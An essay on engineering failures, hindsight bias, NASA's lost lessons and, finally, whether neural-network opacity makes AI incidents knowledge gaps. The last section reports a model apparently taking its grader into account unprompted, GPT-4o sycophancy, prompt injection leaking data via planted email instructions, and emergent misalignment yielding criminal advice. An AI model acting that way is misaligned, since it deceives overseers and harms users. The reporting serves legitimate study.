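If engineers could have predicted a failure with existing theory, its mechanism was already known. *Lessons from Failures for Structural Engineers* (Peraza, 2024) describes a clear example, the roof of the Hartford Coliseum in Connecticut, which collapsed under light snow in 1978. The designer assumed that braces held the main bars firmly at their midpoints. The braces were too flexible, so the length over which the bars could buckle was twice what the designer had assumed.

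Engineers have known since the 18th century that a slender bar buckles at a load of *P* = π²*EI*/*L*², where *E* is the stiffness of the material, *I* depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section and *L* is the length free to bend. Doubling *L* cuts *P* to a quarter. The designer had also ignored bending. Correcting both errors reduced the calculated safe load for some bars at the edge of the roof from 160 kips to 15.

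This test can wrongly suggest that a mechanism was unknown when people knew of the danger but could not calculate it, as with Challenger's O-rings. It can also make a failure look like negligence when the relevant theory was in a journal that nobody in the trade read. And it is easier to find the right theory after seeing which part broke. *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) found that contemporary structural theory could explain all 32 cases it studied. That is good evidence that none involved a new mechanism, but not that the designers could easily have predicted each failure.

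### New experiments

Investigators run tests after almost every serious accident, and what they learn can help show whether knowledge was missing. At the Hyatt Regency, tests by the National Bureau of Standards showed how weak one badly designed connection was, but the steel behaved in familiar ways. For the Millennium Bridge, by contrast, Arup had to measure how people walk on a moving surface, and the results also mattered for footbridges with very different designs.

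The test is less reliable when an inquiry has little money or a narrow task. Investigators who assume that a familiar process broke the part will not pay for experiments that might reveal an unfamiliar one.

### Specific warnings

A specific warning identifies the part and how it might fail, or reports a measurement that contradicts the design. At Hartford, according to Peraza, someone told the engineers that the roof was sagging twice as far as they had calculated. Anyone could see from this that the calculation was wrong, even without knowing about the braces.

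The signs at the Hyatt Regency were vaguer. Peraza says a workman told the architect about a three-quarter-inch sag seven weeks before the hotel opened. Another workman noticed a deformed connection but did not think it was important, and a memo in the first year mentioned deformed handrails. Nobody followed up on the report of the sag or the memo. Communication therefore partly failed, although none of these people had identified the doubled load.

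A lack of written warnings is weak evidence that the failure mechanism was unknown, because engineers who skip a calculation won't discover the problem it would have revealed. A written warning can also mislead, because large projects produce many memos raising concerns, and after an accident investigators notice the one that proved right. They also need to know how many equally serious warnings were not followed by a failure.

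### The competent peer

Terwel, Boot and Nelisse (2014), in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, relate human error to a "standard of good care", roughly the service that normally competent and reasonably diligent practitioners provide. Their example is a new apartment building in Maastricht where five balconies collapsed in 2003, killing two people. During construction, cracks had appeared in the lowest balcony slab, at a concrete ridge beneath a heavily loaded column, and a steel support had seemed to solve the problem. A court fined the engineer of record €22,500 for not checking the ridge adequately and not investigating further after the cracks appeared. Most engineers would regard both the check and the investigation as ordinary duties, so a competent peer would probably have caught the problem.

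If a whole profession shares a false belief, its members will approve one another's mistakes. So if a peer would have missed the error too, that suggests the designers were not unusually careless, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was missing. If the failure was also calculable, the most likely explanation is that the profession had not absorbed what was known. Normal practice can also be bad practice, as the confusion over who designed steel connections in Kansas City shows.

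### The remedy

A new formula or test method introduced after an accident suggests that engineers lacked a way to predict the failure, while a new duty to check suggests that they had one and did not use it. This is probably the weakest of the five tests, because organizations often adopt the remedy they can afford or enforce, and a new clause in a code may only record what specialists already knew. Some remedies, such as interlocks, fit neither description.

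### Where the tests disagree

| Accident | Calculable beforehand? | Subject of new experiments | Specific warnings? | Would a peer have caught it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt Regency | The load, yes; the exact strength, no | This connection | No, only signs of sagging | Yes | Duties and inspections |
| Challenger | No, although past flights showed a trend | This joint | Yes | Yes, and some engineers did | The joint and the launch procedures |
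| Therac-25 | Yes, by reasoning about the program | This machine | Of overdoses, but not of the software errors | The lack of interlocks, yes; the timing error, unclear | Hardware and software |
| Tacoma Narrows | No | Wind acting on bridge decks | Of movement, but not of collapse | No | Formulas and wind tests |
| Millennium Bridge | No | People walking on a moving deck | Only about other bridges | Probably not | Formulas and dampers |
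| Aloha 243 | Slow cracking, yes; sudden linking, no | This joint, then linked cracks in general | Yes | The cracks, yes; the loss of the roof, no | Inspections and design rules |

For Challenger, the calculation test points to a gap in knowledge of the mechanism, but the warnings should count for more. They point to an organizational failure, because managers could have acted on them without the calculation. At the Hyatt Regency, the unknown strength of the connection and the lack of a specific warning might suggest a gap in knowledge, but neither matters much because the doubled load was so easy to find.

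The tests give conflicting results for the Therac-25 partly because the timing error and the missing interlocks were separate mistakes. The results for the Aloha accident also make more sense if we judge the missed cracks and the loss of the roof separately.

The tests give too little credit to practical experience, such as John Roebling's advice on stiff decks and the early reports of swaying footbridges. As a result, nearly every answer for the two bridges misleadingly suggests that knowledge of the mechanism was missing.

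Adding up the answers like votes would be a mistake because it could count the same evidence twice. For example, one memo may show both that a warning existed and that a competent peer noticed the problem.

### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Everyone who applies these tests already knows that the accident happened, which makes it look more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. On average, people gave a British victory a probability of 34% if they had not been told how the war ended and 57% if they had been told that the British won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

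Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and again found hindsight bias. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and estimated the average effect at 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than do about 65% of people who don't know it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a situation closer to an accident inquiry. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Another group saw otherwise similar evidence but also learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A warning about hindsight from the judge did not significantly reduce the effect.

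*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the odds were clear beforehand. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking people to rate medical decisions. In one case, a surgeon chose an operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the decision more favorably if they read that the patient survived, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions.

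The severity of an injury can also influence how experts judge the care that preceded it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases of injury during anesthesia. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

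Hindsight bias and outcome bias both favor a verdict of organizational failure. Hindsight bias makes it seem that a competent peer would have seen the danger, and outcome bias makes the decision to proceed look worse. Once a report has explained the process in a few pages, it is hard to believe that engineers didn't understand it before the accident.

These experiments do not show how biased a real inquiry is, because most participants spent minutes on a short description, while investigators may spend months on documents and tests. A joint's failure is also evidence about the joint, so it is reasonable to think the joint more dangerous afterward, but it is a mistake to assume that people had that evidence before the failure.

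### Settling what people knew before judging them

Investigators can limit hindsight bias by agreeing on what people knew at each date before they discuss whether anyone acted badly. They would record each document's date, recipients and contents, then judge each decision only by the information that had reached the person making it. For the Aloha accident, they would separately judge Boeing's original design in the 1960s, its first warning about fatigue in 1974 and the airline's inspections in 1988.

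A timeline does not remove the bias completely, because the people compiling it already know which documents mattered. They can partly correct for this by including warnings about parts that never failed. They could also mix the original drawings with drawings of sound structures, give them all to engineers who do not know about the accident, and count how many find the fault. This would be a much better version of the peer test, but it would not work for the Hyatt Regency connection because that is now a standard teaching example.

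Another safeguard against hindsight bias is to explain how events might have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that this reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. For example, an investigator could write down why someone might have expected Challenger's joint to hold, using only evidence available the night before the launch.

### What surveys of structural failures found

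Surveys of structural failures might show how often each kind of accident happens, but most were not designed to. The best-known is *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (Matousek and Schneider, 1976), a Swiss study of 800 cases. According to Terwel and colleagues, the cases came from insurance companies. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) summarizes many of the Swiss study's results.

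For 723 of the cases, Matousek and Schneider recorded how the people responsible had treated the influence that started the damage. Those people had not considered it in 26% of cases, had considered it incorrectly in another 26%, and had considered it insufficiently in 16%. In 22% they had considered it and accepted the risk, and the remaining 10% were unclear. The people who accepted the risk knew about the danger. "Not considered" is harder to interpret, since it could cover a forgotten snow load as well as an effect that nobody had discovered.

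A chart in Peraza's presentation gives the reasons for 295 failures in which engineers were at fault:

| Reason recorded by Matousek and Schneider | Share | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient knowledge | 36% | Mostly unabsorbed knowledge or poor training |
| Underestimating an influence | 16% | Could be any kind |
| Ignorance, carelessness or negligence | 14% | Combines not knowing with not taking care |
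| Forgetfulness or error | 13% | Process failure |
| Relying on others without enough checking | 9% | Process failure |
| Objectively unknown situation | 7% | Mechanism gap, or an unknown fact about the site |
| Unclear responsibilities, choice of poor quality and other reasons | 5% | Mostly organizational |

The survey thus distinguished what an engineer did not know from what was objectively unknown, and the first was about five times as common. But the 7%, or about 21 cases, is not a reliable count of mechanism gaps. An undetected cavity under a foundation may be objectively unknown even though engineers understand how a cavity makes a building sink. A mechanism gap could also be classified as an underestimated influence. Tacoma Narrows would fit that category, though a strict assessor might put it under insufficient knowledge.

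A survey by Walker, which Frühwald and colleagues also summarize, attributes 90% of failures to gross human errors that checking and supervision could reduce. That figure includes 7% for "unforeseeable" misuse, sabotage, natural catastrophe and deterioration, which checking could hardly have prevented. Another 43% involved a poor appreciation of the loads or of how the structure or its connections behaved. This category combines designers who overlooked published knowledge with those who had none to consult.

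*Analysis of Recent U.S. Structural and Construction Failures* (Eldukair and Ayyub, 1991) covers 604 failures from 1975 to 1986. Frühwald and colleagues report that the cases came from the magazine *Engineering News-Record*, and that 86% involved reinforced concrete and only 3% timber. They warn that many timber buildings have no engineer and may never appear in such a magazine. The sample therefore partly reflects what the magazine's editors considered news, as would any shares of causes calculated from it.

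The source of the cases can greatly change the result. Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch collections with 741 cases in total. The main cause arose during design in 15% of the cases from a construction newspaper, 26% of those from arbitration rulings and 61% of those from a confidential reporting system. The newspaper mostly covered visible damage, while engineers and building inspectors often reported design mistakes before construction.

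Surveys that list one main cause per failure also work poorly for cases like the ice rink roof that collapsed at Bad Reichenhall, Germany, in the winter of 2005–06. According to Frühwald and colleagues, the glue in its wooden girders could not withstand humid air, the roof had often leaked, and the structural calculations contained errors. Investigators could reasonably attribute the collapse to materials, maintenance or design.

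*Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) cites many studies that identify human error, not technical deficiency, as the primary cause of structural failures. The studies agree partly because of how error is defined. An essay in STRUCTURE magazine argues that physical laws cannot make mistakes, so every structural failure is fundamentally human. By that definition, human error accounts for 100% of failures, including those that no one at the time could have predicted.

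The engineer Dov Kaminetzky also held that all failures are human errors, but he divided them into errors of knowledge, performance and intent, which roughly correspond to ignorance, carelessness and greed. This division is more useful because each kind needs a different remedy. Frühwald and colleagues note that training can reduce ignorance but does little about carelessness or greed. The division still does not show whether the missing knowledge was available to teach.

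Duckenfield addressed the question more directly and found no new type of failure among the 32 Irish cases. The sample is small, and Duckenfield chose the cases partly for their interesting lessons. Irish structures also tend to be smaller and less innovative than those elsewhere, so their failures are less likely to reveal new mechanisms. But the finding agrees with Peraza's judgment that few failures come from the limits of engineering knowledge, and with the low share of objectively unknown situations in the Swiss survey. In ordinary buildings, unknown mechanisms probably cause a small minority of failures, though no survey has measured the share.

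## Why organizational lessons fade and similar disasters recur

If most failures happen even though somebody already knew enough to prevent them, people could prevent many accidents by applying the lessons of earlier ones. Few organizations have had a better chance to do so than NASA. The Rogers Commission explained the loss of Challenger in detail, and NASA made many of the changes it recommended. On February 1, 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Investigators found many of the same faults.

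### The foam strike and the missing photographs

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA (2011) describes the largest piece as 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), it breached the reinforced carbon panels that protected the wing's leading edge from heat. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, superheated air entered the wing and melted its aluminum structure, and the shuttle broke up.

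Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three requests for military pictures of the wing:

- **January 17:** The engineers who had reviewed the film asked a shuttle manager to obtain images.
- **January 21:** A manager at United Space Alliance, NASA's main shuttle contractor, asked on behalf of employees who were assessing the damage.
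- **January 21:** Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the damage assessment, wrote to his own department, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

The next morning NASA asked the military to prepare, then canceled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, but not the engineers analyzing the strike. According to notes that the Board obtained, she said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could show.

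Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, a mathematical model of how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat tiles. Crater was suited to debris of about three cubic inches, and the foam was roughly 400 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model. It predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles. A similar calculation suggested that debris could penetrate the carbon panels at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than the ice used to calibrate that calculation.

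Columbia's loss was mainly an organizational failure and involved no unknown physical process. During the flight, a NASA tile specialist wrote that damage depended on the foam's size and speed and that a large enough piece could lead to the loss of the vehicle, though he expected only minor damage this time. NASA had never tested what foam from that part of the tank would do to a wing's leading edge, so the belief that the carbon panels could withstand it was poorly founded as well as false.

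### How close was the parallel with Challenger?

Sally Ride, who served on both the Challenger and Columbia inquiries, noticed "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia accident. NASA had come to accept foam strikes as it had accepted O-ring erosion, a pattern Diane Vaughan described as the normalization of deviance. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters after breaking off the same part of the tank as the foam that later struck Columbia. Managers gave this incident a lower status than earlier ones, then postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight.

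Managers again reversed the burden of proof by requiring Columbia's engineers to show a "mandatory need" for images, when only the images could reveal how bad the damage was.

The parallel between Challenger and Columbia is not exact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no series of memos expressing growing concern about foam, like the one about O-rings. NASA also could not respond to the foam strike by postponing the launch, because Columbia was already in orbit when engineers noticed it. The Board says NASA moved the booster joint to a less critical category before Challenger flew, which conflicts with the Rogers Commission's account.

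Investigators who set out to compare two accidents tend to notice similarities, so the fate of individual reforms after 1986 is better evidence than those similarities that NASA had lost some of its lessons.

### What became of the reforms of 1986

| Change recommended after Challenger | What NASA did | State by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| A redesigned booster joint | Redesigned and requalified the booster over 32 months | Still in place |
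| A review of the shuttle's management structure | Moved control from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters, then back in 1996 | Reversed |
| An independent safety office with direct authority | Opened an office in July 1986, but the field centers kept their own safety staff, who depended on other programs for money | Never fully carried out |
| Enough staff to oversee safety | Cut staff, transferred safety work to a contractor and removed more than half of the mandatory inspection points | Reversed |
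| A flight rate that matched NASA's resources | Tied launches to a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station | Schedule pressure had returned |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) and the Board's chapter on organizational causes describe this history. They also show that NASA never put some of the lessons into practice, rather than forgetting them later. It never gave the safety office the authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and Congress's auditors complained in 1990 that the agency still had no independent and effective safety organization.

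People at NASA still remembered Challenger when the 1996 move happened. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, argued that the move would restore the flawed structure of 1986. He resigned after NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, overruled him, but returned in 2002 as NASA's most senior safety official. When a colleague raised the possibility of photographing Columbia, O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. He had clearly not forgotten Challenger, so the safety office's weak position probably mattered more here than anyone's memory.

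### When the people who remember leave

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, argued in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that organizations have no memory. Only people remember, and they retire or change jobs. Someone who has never heard of the accident behind a rule may then see the rule as a pointless expense and remove it. Kletz recommended recording, alongside each rule, the reason for it and an account of the accident that led to it.

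Boeing had been transferring responsibility for the Crater model from engineers in California to a team in Houston, and completed the transfer in January 2003, the month Columbia flew. The engineer who ran the model had formal training but had used it only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but he did not consult the more experienced engineers in California.

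The whole shuttle program had lost many experienced people. Between 1993 and 2002 its workforce fell from 30,091 to 17,462, and NASA's own part of it fell from 3,781 to 1,718. At headquarters, only 12 of 120 shuttle staff remained. Kletz assumes in his explanation that people leave in the ordinary course of a career, but NASA lost many of its people because it was trying to save money.

### When success looks like proof of safety

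In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less oversight by NASA. An independent safety panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

By the time Columbia was lost, the shuttle had flown 87 missions since Challenger without a major accident. If each flight has a chance *p* of disaster, and the flights are independent, the chance of completing *n* flights safely is:

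(1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% risk per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is about 42%. With a 2% risk, it is still about 17%. Such a long run of successes is therefore poor evidence that the risk was acceptably low. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment similarly estimated that a shuttle with 98% reliability had a 50-50 chance of being lost within 34 flights.

The reasoning about foam was even weaker. Before Columbia's launch, officials justified further flights partly on the grounds that foam had caused no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights. But foam from the left bipod ramp came off on only about 10% of flights with usable images. At that rate, it would have come off on about 11 of the 112 flights. Even if each loss had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, the shuttle would have had a 31% chance of surviving all 11.

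During the flight, Ham wrote that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board inferred that she was already thinking about the next mission, which NASA would have to delay if the rationale did not hold up.

### Budgets, schedules and lessons in a database

In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set a goal of cutting the shuttle's budget by 3% to 5% a year. According to the Board, NASA was responding to a perception that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission, for example by adding too many layers of inspection. The budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade.

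Expert opinion on these cuts was mixed at the time. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration found that the early savings had come mainly from greater efficiency. Two years later, the safety panel that had criticized the Kraft report found that the new contracting arrangements had not created unacceptable risks. By 1999, however, a team chartered by NASA was warning that the program used past success to justify greater risk and that its safety staff were not independent enough. NASA responded in part, ending its staff cuts early and hiring several hundred people, but the team's main criticisms still applied in 2003.

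NASA also recorded its lessons without making sure anyone used them. Its Lessons Learned Information System was a large database that managers could consult if they wished. The Navy's nuclear propulsion program, by contrast, had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident since 1996. It also recorded the reasons for every technical requirement, as Kletz recommended, and appointed its director to a term of at least eight years.

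The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, began two months after the Thresher sank in 1963 and was still running 40 years later. Its own organization verified that submarines met the requirements, and program managers could not relax them without that organization's approval. The Navy programs show that an organizational lesson can last for decades if the organization keeps training people in it and gives someone the authority to enforce it. But the Board chose them as good examples, so they don't show how often such methods work.

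Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the Board did not trust renewed vigilance alone to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It therefore wanted an independent engineering authority that would outlast the sense of urgency.

### Can anyone measure how fast lessons fade?

*Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) treats forgetting as the loss of knowledge that an organization had acquired. The best-known attempt to measure this loss is Madsen and Desai's 2010 study of orbital launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. It used logistic regression to test whether an organization's past successes and failures predicted the result of its next launch. It also estimated how quickly the benefit of each kind of experience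 wore off.

Organizations with past failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years, and half of that from a success in about eight months. About 14% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after 17 years, the time between Challenger and Columbia.

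But Madsen and Desai inferred "knowledge" from launch results and did not test what engineers remembered. Their statistical method may also be at fault. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists their study among several that predict the next result from running totals of successes and failures. The paper tested that method in 1,000 trials on random data, where every attempt had a 1% chance of failure and nobody learned anything. The method found statistically significant effects in around half the trials or more, when it should have done so in about 5%.

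The error comes from the way the data are grouped:

1. Take all the attempts made after the same number of earlier failures.
2. Each complete group consists of a run of successes followed by one failure, because that failure starts the next group.
3. Within the group, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate.
4. To offset this false trend, the regression makes earlier failures appear to reduce the risk of another one.

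The result looks like complacency after success and learning after failure, even though the data contain neither. When the researchers applied a different method to liver transplants, they found little evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. They did not reanalyze the launch data, and the adjustment for fading knowledge may have reduced the problem in Madsen and Desai's study. Still, the 89% and 34% figures are too uncertain to support much of an argument. A University of Colorado Denver press release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), went further, saying that organizations that fail spectacularly often flourish more in the long run. It would be risky for a manager to rely on that claim.

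In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed and tested a model of why organizations sometimes revert to old ways. In the model, a serious error makes a firm focus more on safety and less on other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. Firms then alternate between periods of learning and forgetting. This pattern fits NASA better than steady decay does, because NASA returned control of the shuttle to the center that had held it before Challenger. The model also suggests that safety reforms are most vulnerable when people begin to feel that the reforms have cost too much, as NASA's managers did in 1991. But many explanations would fit an agency with two shuttle accidents, so NASA's history only weakly supports this one.

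### Do major bridges fail every thirty years?

In *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart. Their cases included the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907) and Tacoma Narrows (1940). Several steel box-girder bridges failed around 1970, and other people later added the Millennium Bridge (2000) to the sequence.

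Thirty years is roughly one generation of engineers. One generation develops a type of bridge and understands its limits. The next inherits a design that works and makes it longer or lighter until a previously minor effect becomes dangerous. This extends Kletz's argument to a whole profession, and the change from stiff to flexible suspension bridges before 1940 fits it well.

The claim that failures recur at a regular interval is much less convincing. It rests on five gaps between failures that were selected after the fact. The list omits the suspension bridges that fell at Wheeling in 1854 and at Niagara in 1889, only seven and ten years after failures that are on it. Among suspension bridges wrecked by wind, the gap before Tacoma Narrows was 51 years. The Millennium Bridge is on the list but did not collapse. An engineer can reasonably worry about a design that has gone a generation without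 trouble, but not expect trouble in any particular year.

### Are physical lessons easier to keep?

Organizational lessons may fade because people have to act on them again every day. A physical lesson can become part of a formula, a building code or an interlock, which then protects people who have never heard of the accident. The shuttle offers some support for this explanation, since the redesigned booster joint stayed in place while NASA reversed changes to management and inspection. The Therac-20's hardware also protected patients from a software error that nobody knew about.

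Lessons built into a design can be lost when the design changes. AECL dropped the hardware interlocks used on its earlier machines when it developed the Therac-25, and bridge designers of the 1930s left out the stiffening that John Roebling had recommended. Formulas can't fully preserve such lessons either, because they cover only the effects included in them. Designers of later machines and bridges still have to know why the earlier safeguards were there.

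Commercial aviation has retained both organizational and theoretical lessons unusually well. Downer attributes this to "recursive practice", in which manufacturers learn from how aircraft perform in service, and "design stability", in which they keep new designs close to old ones. A lesson from one jetliner is therefore likely to apply to the next. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for the same approach to work as well.

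Aviation also has far more flights to learn from than NASA did with the shuttle, which flew only four to eight times a year for most of the 1990s. But airlines and manufacturers have to keep making sacrifices to learn from them. Downer says in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that this learning required companies to investigate close calls as well as crashes, accept findings of fault and forgo tempting innovations. He adds that regulators could not fully enforce these habits, because the habits depended on judgments such as how much a new design differed from an old one.

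### The Boeing door plug and the Titan submersible

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Downer wrote before the investigation was complete, when early reports suggested that bolts were missing. He saw such a basic mistake as a sign that Boeing's culture had deteriorated, though he cautioned against drawing large conclusions from a small sample.

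The NTSB's final report in 2025 confirmed that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had put them back. Boeing had a procedure for recording such removals, but the NTSB found that it had not given workers enough training, guidance or oversight to follow it consistently. The NTSB also criticized the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with that procedure. The bolts were an adequate physical safeguard, but they depended on one person reinstalling them and another checking.

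The carbon-fiber hull of the Titan submersible imploded on June 18, 2023, during a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. In its 2025 report, the US Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable and that the operator, OceanGate, had not followed established practices for design, testing and maintenance. The Coast Guard also found that data from the hull's sensors after a 2022 dive should have led the company to investigate, and that employees feared losing their jobs if they raised safety concerns. Forgetting had less to do with this accident, because OceanGate knew that other operators had their submersibles independently certified and chose not to do the same. Better records of past accidents would have done little to change that decision, but a regulator with the power to stop the dives could have prevented the accident.

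## Does the opacity of neural networks make every AI incident a gap in knowledge?

OceanGate's engineers could say what each part of the Titan submersible was for, but the makers of a neural network cannot do this for most of its parts. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little until the network predicts text well or succeeds at set tasks. The resulting network is *opaque*, meaning that people, including its makers, cannot say how the learned parameters produce a given output.

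Opacity suggests a simple argument about AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system is implicated in harm:

1. Nobody can fully say how a network's parameters produced a particular output.
2. If nobody can state the mechanism of an accident, the accident comes from a mechanism gap.
3. Incidents caused by a network's output therefore come from mechanism gaps by default.

The conclusion would suit a company whose chatbot had harmed someone, because no amount of checking could have supplied an explanation that nobody had.

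### What researchers can trace inside a model

Researchers who try to explain networks from the inside often study activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features, each of which responds to a limited range of texts and often has a recognizable theme. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They could strengthen or weaken a single feature, a technique called steering, and see how the model's answers changed. Because steering changes the feature directly, it can show that the feature affects behavior rather than merely accompanying it.

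Other methods detect things that a model's written reasoning leaves out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that read the model's activations found signs that the model was taking its grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers steered Claude Fable 5 against a similar representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training scores fell.

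Networks may also be more orderly than many researchers assumed. In an essay on his audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, concluded that about 90% of its neurons had one main function and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes the essay and calls its conclusion a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how thousands of them jointly produce a sentence.

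*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that people overseeing a model would ideally be able to ask. They include whether the model has an objective it would not admit to, and whether its stated reasoning led to its answer or merely rationalized it. Steinhardt's organization, Transluce, hopes to train a separate AI system to answer them, which suggests that existing tools cannot do so reliably.

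The first premise is therefore true as worded, because nobody can trace an output all the way back through the parameters. But investigators can sometimes find an internal feature that controls a type of behavior, and that partial explanation may be enough to act on.

### Foreseeing harm without an inner explanation

The second premise sets too high a standard for explanation. Investigators do not treat every pilot error as a gap in neuroscience, even though nobody can trace a pilot's mistake through the pilot's brain cells. They ask whether people knew that tired pilots misread instruments. Knowing that something fails can be enough to prevent harm, even when nobody knows why it fails, as with metal fatigue.

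Researchers had similar knowledge of language models before many of the incidents involving them. Lin, Hilton and Evans had studied the models' false answers by 2022. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues described *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, and Greshake and colleagues described *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in a web page or email. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites all three studies. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and security testers extracted private data from Microsoft's Copilot by planting instructions in an email.

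A company could have prepared for either problem without knowing how the model works internally. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into the system's design, the context in which it runs, and errors in how it processes information. For a prompt injection that leaks private data, their remedies include cleaning text before it reaches the model and blocking websites known to contain malicious instructions, both of which work from outside the model.

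The best reply to this objection is that a company can know about a tendency without knowing when it will appear or how bad it will be. OpenAI knew about sycophancy but was still unsure what had caused it in the GPT-4o update. It suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to produce it. Similarly, the early reports of swaying footbridges did not show how large a crowd would cause trouble.

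Rare failures strengthen the case that some AI incidents reflect a gap in knowledge. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A company that tests 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing one. If the released model then holds ten million conversations a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers daily. A good theory might let engineers predict that rate before release, even though these tests cannot measure it.

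How much opacity matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to let a model read strangers' emails and send private files needs to know only that prompt injection happens. A company choosing between two versions of a model needs to know which is more sycophantic, and it can often find out by testing both. Opacity is a serious obstacle when the decision depends on the rate of a behavior too rare to measure, or on a behavior nobody has thought to test for.

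### Emergent misalignment, the best candidate for a real gap

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered a behavior that researchers call *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

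Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

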